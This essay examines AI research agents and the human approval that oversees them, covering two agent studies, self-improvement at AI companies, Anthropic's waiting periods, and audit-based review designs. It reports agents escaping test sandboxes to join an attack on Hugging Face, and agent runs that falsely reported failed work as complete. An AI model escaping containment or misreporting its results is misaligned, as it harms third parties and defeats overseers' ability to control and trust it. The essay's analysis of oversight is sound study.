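The agents also made poor use of criticism. A separate agent reviewed each draft, seeing only the paper itself, and outside AI tools also gave opinions. In about fifteen rounds, the separate agent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later raised, such as that the author had hand-picked the personality traits to study. The research agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

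AI could apparently tell that the papers were weak, but it could not work out how to rescue the projects. Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about the first finding, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as good.

They also gave the test on detecting unfamiliar data to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. It found a better dataset than Opus had but made most of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, though in the opposite way from Opus, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

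Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches to the questions, but the scores were so low that this bias probably didn't change the verdict. More seriously, the agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent.

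The models are also out of date. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test the earlier Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. Even Opus 4.8 can do better in another system. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that it did the coding and experiments for Google's ScientistTwo, which produced papers that reviewers judged comparable to accepted ones. But ScientistTwo could score each attempt automatically. This loose comparison suggests that Opus 4.8 could do good research once people had defined success, but struggled when it had to judge its own progress.

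### When human direction gets in the way

Gusev and Bernal Neira had the opposite experience. Their agents produced far more once people stopped directing them. Their earlier tools kept a person in charge of each step and never got far enough for the researchers to judge. Without a person approving each step, the agents had results within a day.

One reason to hand research decisions to an AI agent is that waiting for a person to decide leaves the agent idle. If an agent needs a decision after every hour of work and the person takes three hours to reply, the agent is idle three quarters of the time. A faster agent would be idle for an even larger share of the time, because it would reach the next decision sooner. A laboratory can reduce the waiting by letting the agent make more of the decisions, even if they are somewhat worse than a person's.

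The agents in the two studies also had different tasks. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents could look for promising problems anywhere in a field and keep whatever worked, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to answer one question that somebody else had chosen. Finding something publishable in a whole field is much easier than answering a particular question, but it is less useful to someone who needs that answer.

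The evidence for leaving agents alone is still limited. Gusev and Bernal Neira changed their procedure while better models were appearing, although they got some of their results from a model that had been public for almost two months. They have not checked most of the output. Their experience is good evidence that supervising every step slows agents down, but it does not show that agents choose questions as well as good scientists do. To test that, someone would need to give identical agents the same scope, with and without human direction, and ask experts to judge the results without knowing which agents had been directed.

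### Human steering at AI companies

AI companies have an unusually strong incentive to automate their own research, and they can use their best models to do it. Even so, in October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. AI was automating some components, but people were still involved.

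*AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI was writing 91.3% of the company's code changes by September. Only 11.9% of changes were autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% still needed people to steer or contribute to the work.

If those 88.1% of changes took people as long as before AI, and all changes were the same size, automating the rest would let the same staff make only about 14% more changes. But the number of rounds is a poor measure of human effort, because three messages telling an agent to continue count the same as three redesigns. The figure shows that people take part in most changes, but not how much time they spend on each.

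Something other than people may limit how fast these companies can do research. As 凤凰网 points out, training a large model takes months, and building data centres and expanding chip production can take years. If that work is the main limit, a company could automate every human decision and still gain little speed.

In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI now helps researchers design models, generate training data and find faults. The company released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu said people would continue to oversee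 the process, and he did not claim that it runs by itself.

The October and November statements are hard to reconcile fully. AI's contribution may have grown quickly in the autumn, after the period the October figures cover. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing AI's help with particular models, which it could have given even if the speed of the whole process changed little. The October report is better evidence because it was a formal assessment, while an executive interviewed about a successful series of products has good reason to sound optimistic.

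An estimate for Anthropic suggests a larger effect. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, with substantial uncertainty. That help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

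People could still be slowing research despite a near-doubling. The people at Anthropic could be directing twice as much work as before while agents wait for more direction. To find out, the company would have to measure how long its agents wait for people and how long they wait for computing power.

#### How soon full automation might come

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

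The researcher Ege Erdil expects automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published later that month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

If Patel is right, human taste could stop limiting AI research before a doctoral student who starts in 2027 graduates. On Erdil's median estimate, some work would still need people for another 14 years. A lot depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics, where agents can test a proof in Lean. Agents can similarly improve an algorithm by trying changes and keeping those that raise its score. The questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score, and the researchers do not know how much of the progress at AI companies depends on such questions. If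 very little of it does, agents could automate most AI research without acquiring much taste.

### Reasons to keep human approval

People might still want to approve research after AI becomes better at directing it, partly so that someone is responsible for the results. A patient harmed by a bad result needs someone who can explain the decision and pay compensation. AI agents have no money or professional licence to lose, and Gusev and Bernal Neira note that authorship rules don't allow AI tools to be listed as authors. Responsibility requires an identifiable person or institution, but it doesn't always take much of anyone's time. For example, a hospital can be liable for an X-ray machine without an employee checking every image by hand.

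People also disagree about values. Whether to spend a research budget on malaria or dementia depends partly on how much weight to give different people's suffering, and no experiment can settle that. AI could estimate how many lives each choice would save, and it might predict how citizens would vote. But people who lose a decision have more reason to accept it if they had a say than if a model correctly predicted that they would lose. This is a good argument for human control of broad priorities, which a government might set once a year, but a weak one for having people choose which of fifty similar compounds to test next.

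Requiring people to *understand* AI's results would take far more human time. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a declaration from September 2026 in which more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that AI companies harm the subject by treating its problems as benchmarks. If researchers in a field refused to build on results nobody understood, the field could progress only as fast as people learn. Medical researchers have less reason to be so strict, since most patients would take an effective drug that nobody can explain, and doctors have used some such drugs for decades.

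Safety is another concern. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had escaped from their isolated environments onto the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". The danger could be greater when agents help build other AI systems, because a flaw in one model's goals might pass to the next.

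The safety argument for human approval depends partly on what people can check. People have less reason to require approval for every step if they find reliable ways to test what AI systems are trying to do. Approval also makes research safer only if the people who give it can recognise a dangerous step, so it offers very little protection when agents do work that no person understands.

### Anthropic's waiting periods

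Proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, are an example of limiting research by choice. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including speed limits to prevent AI from building its own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not think AI can do this yet, but thinks it may be able to soon.

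Under the proposal, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has already adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future AI, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

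A wait of this kind uses no human time by itself, but it gives people time to test the model before it affects the next one. These delays add up if each AI model helps to build the next, whereas the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait for a prize holds up no other research.

They add up to less than the length of the waits, however, because research continues with the previous model. If a new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs:

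delay per model = w × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose the new model would double the speed of research. In a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 30 days with the new model, so it loses 30 days. If the new model would make research only 20% faster, the company loses 10 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the total delay with a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

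| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The two analyses agree partly because they share a forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

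Anthropic is delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the delay. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although this may be slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay.

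None of these measures would provide the extra year or two that, according to Gould and Bostock, Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. People could slow AI research much more if they chose to, but so far they have proposed rules that would slow it by months.

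### Whether approval rules last

If each model doubles the speed of research, as assumed above, a company that waits 60 days when its rivals do not could fall a month behind with every model. That is a serious disadvantage when a rival can release four models in just over a month. Amodei wrote in September that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Amodei's company was winning such a race, and doubts that companies in one should regulate themselves.

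A company can adopt a voluntary rule despite competition. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after raising $81 billion in its stock market debut, when it had new shareholders to please. But the 14-day wait is short, and Anthropic can end its experiment whenever the wait becomes expensive. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the wait applies only to Anthropic's own models.

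A law could remove the disadvantage among companies in one country, but it would not bind companies elsewhere. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown safety requires, so any adequate rule would probably need international agreement.

Approval rules will probably last longer in fields where people can't seek approval elsewhere. A company that wants to sell a drug in a country needs approval from that country's regulator, even if a regulator abroad is quicker. But if a journal insists on human approval and takes six months, authors can submit to another that accepts AI review and takes a day. The slower journal will keep its authors only if readers or employers value its approval more.

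#### Signatures without review

A rule requiring human approval can also stay in force after reviewers have stopped checking the work. Someone who has to approve 200 results in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is enough to read a summary and sign but not to check an analysis. Human approval then hardly slows research and gives people little protection.

Peer review already gives some reason to worry. More than a fifth of the ICML reviewers who were barred from using AI later admitted to using it, and the organisers could not easily enforce the ban.

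*Liability* gives people a reason to do the reviews they sign for. A six-hour review costs about $415 of a reviewer's time. If auditors investigate 2% of signed results and can always tell when nobody did the review, the penalty for signing without reviewing has to exceed about $20,750 to outweigh the time saved. A regulator that investigated more often could use a smaller penalty. But very large penalties for honest mistakes could make reviewers refuse to approve anything unusual, which would slow research far more than the reviewing itself does.

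The *random audits* that could test AI reviewers could also test the people who approve papers. Suppose a journal hides ten papers with known serious faults among those an approver sees in a year. An approver who catches only 30% of such faults has about a 3% chance of missing all ten, while one who approves papers without looking will miss them all.

This test doesn't show whether the approver did the work personally. Someone who secretly gave every paper to a good AI reviewer might do very well. If the journal only wants to catch faults, it has no reason to object and might as well use the AI reviewer openly. If it wants a person's judgement, it also needs evidence of how the person reached the decision, such as notes or an occasional interview about a paper they approved.

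Amodei proposes a law requiring AI companies to have independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could see whether staff tested a model during a waiting period and whether anyone used it for forbidden research. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They are a more credible safeguard than a signed statement from the company, provided the company cannot choose evaluators who will overlook violations.

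### Approving programmes instead of results

People could make approval manageable by approving whole research programmes instead of individual results. If an institute's agents produced 10,000 results a year in 50 programmes, and people spent six hours on each result, approval would take 60,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of 30 people.

Suppose the institute instead spends 40 hours studying each programme before approving it, then eight hours every quarter deciding whether it should continue. That takes 72 hours per programme and 3,600 hours in total, which is 94% fewer hours and less than two people's work. The approvers can concentrate on what the programme is for, what it may do and when it should stop, which are the decisions where disagreements over values matter most.

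To see what this arrangement lets through, suppose that 200 of the results are wrong and that people reviewing results individually would catch 30% of the errors, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did. Suppose also that another 100 results are correct but dangerous enough that a person should decide whether anyone may use them. The institute could use an AI filter to flag these. In the last row of the table, the filter catches 90% of the dangerous results and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so people review 288 results individually.

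| What people approve | Human hours a year | Wrong results that pass | Dangerous results that pass without a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 60,000 | 140 | 0 |
| Programmes only | 3,600 | 200 | 100 |
| Programmes and flagged results | 5,328 | About 199 | 10 |

Approving programmes catches almost no ordinary errors, so the institute would also need AI reviewers and an audit. Auditing a random 300 results, at three days each, would add 7,200 hours. The total would still be about a fifth of the time people would need to review every result.

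The saving grows with output. If the same 50 programmes produced 100,000 results a year, approving each one would take 300 people, while approving only the programmes and flagged results would take about ten. Human time would still rise with output, because the filter would flag more results, but much more slowly.

The institute would also have less chance to notice a programme changing course. Each programme now produces 50 results between quarterly reviews and would produce 500 after the tenfold increase. A project that began by looking for antiviral drugs could spend weeks studying how viruses evade them before anyone decided whether it should. The agents' progress reports may not reveal the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of complete scientific workflows in which three quarters of one agent system's failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. Approvers should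 therefore look at a few randomly chosen results as well as the agents' summary.

The institute can treat programmes differently. If one of the 50 works with dangerous viruses, people could approve each of its 200 results. At six hours each, that would take 1,200 hours a year, a little over half of one person's working time.
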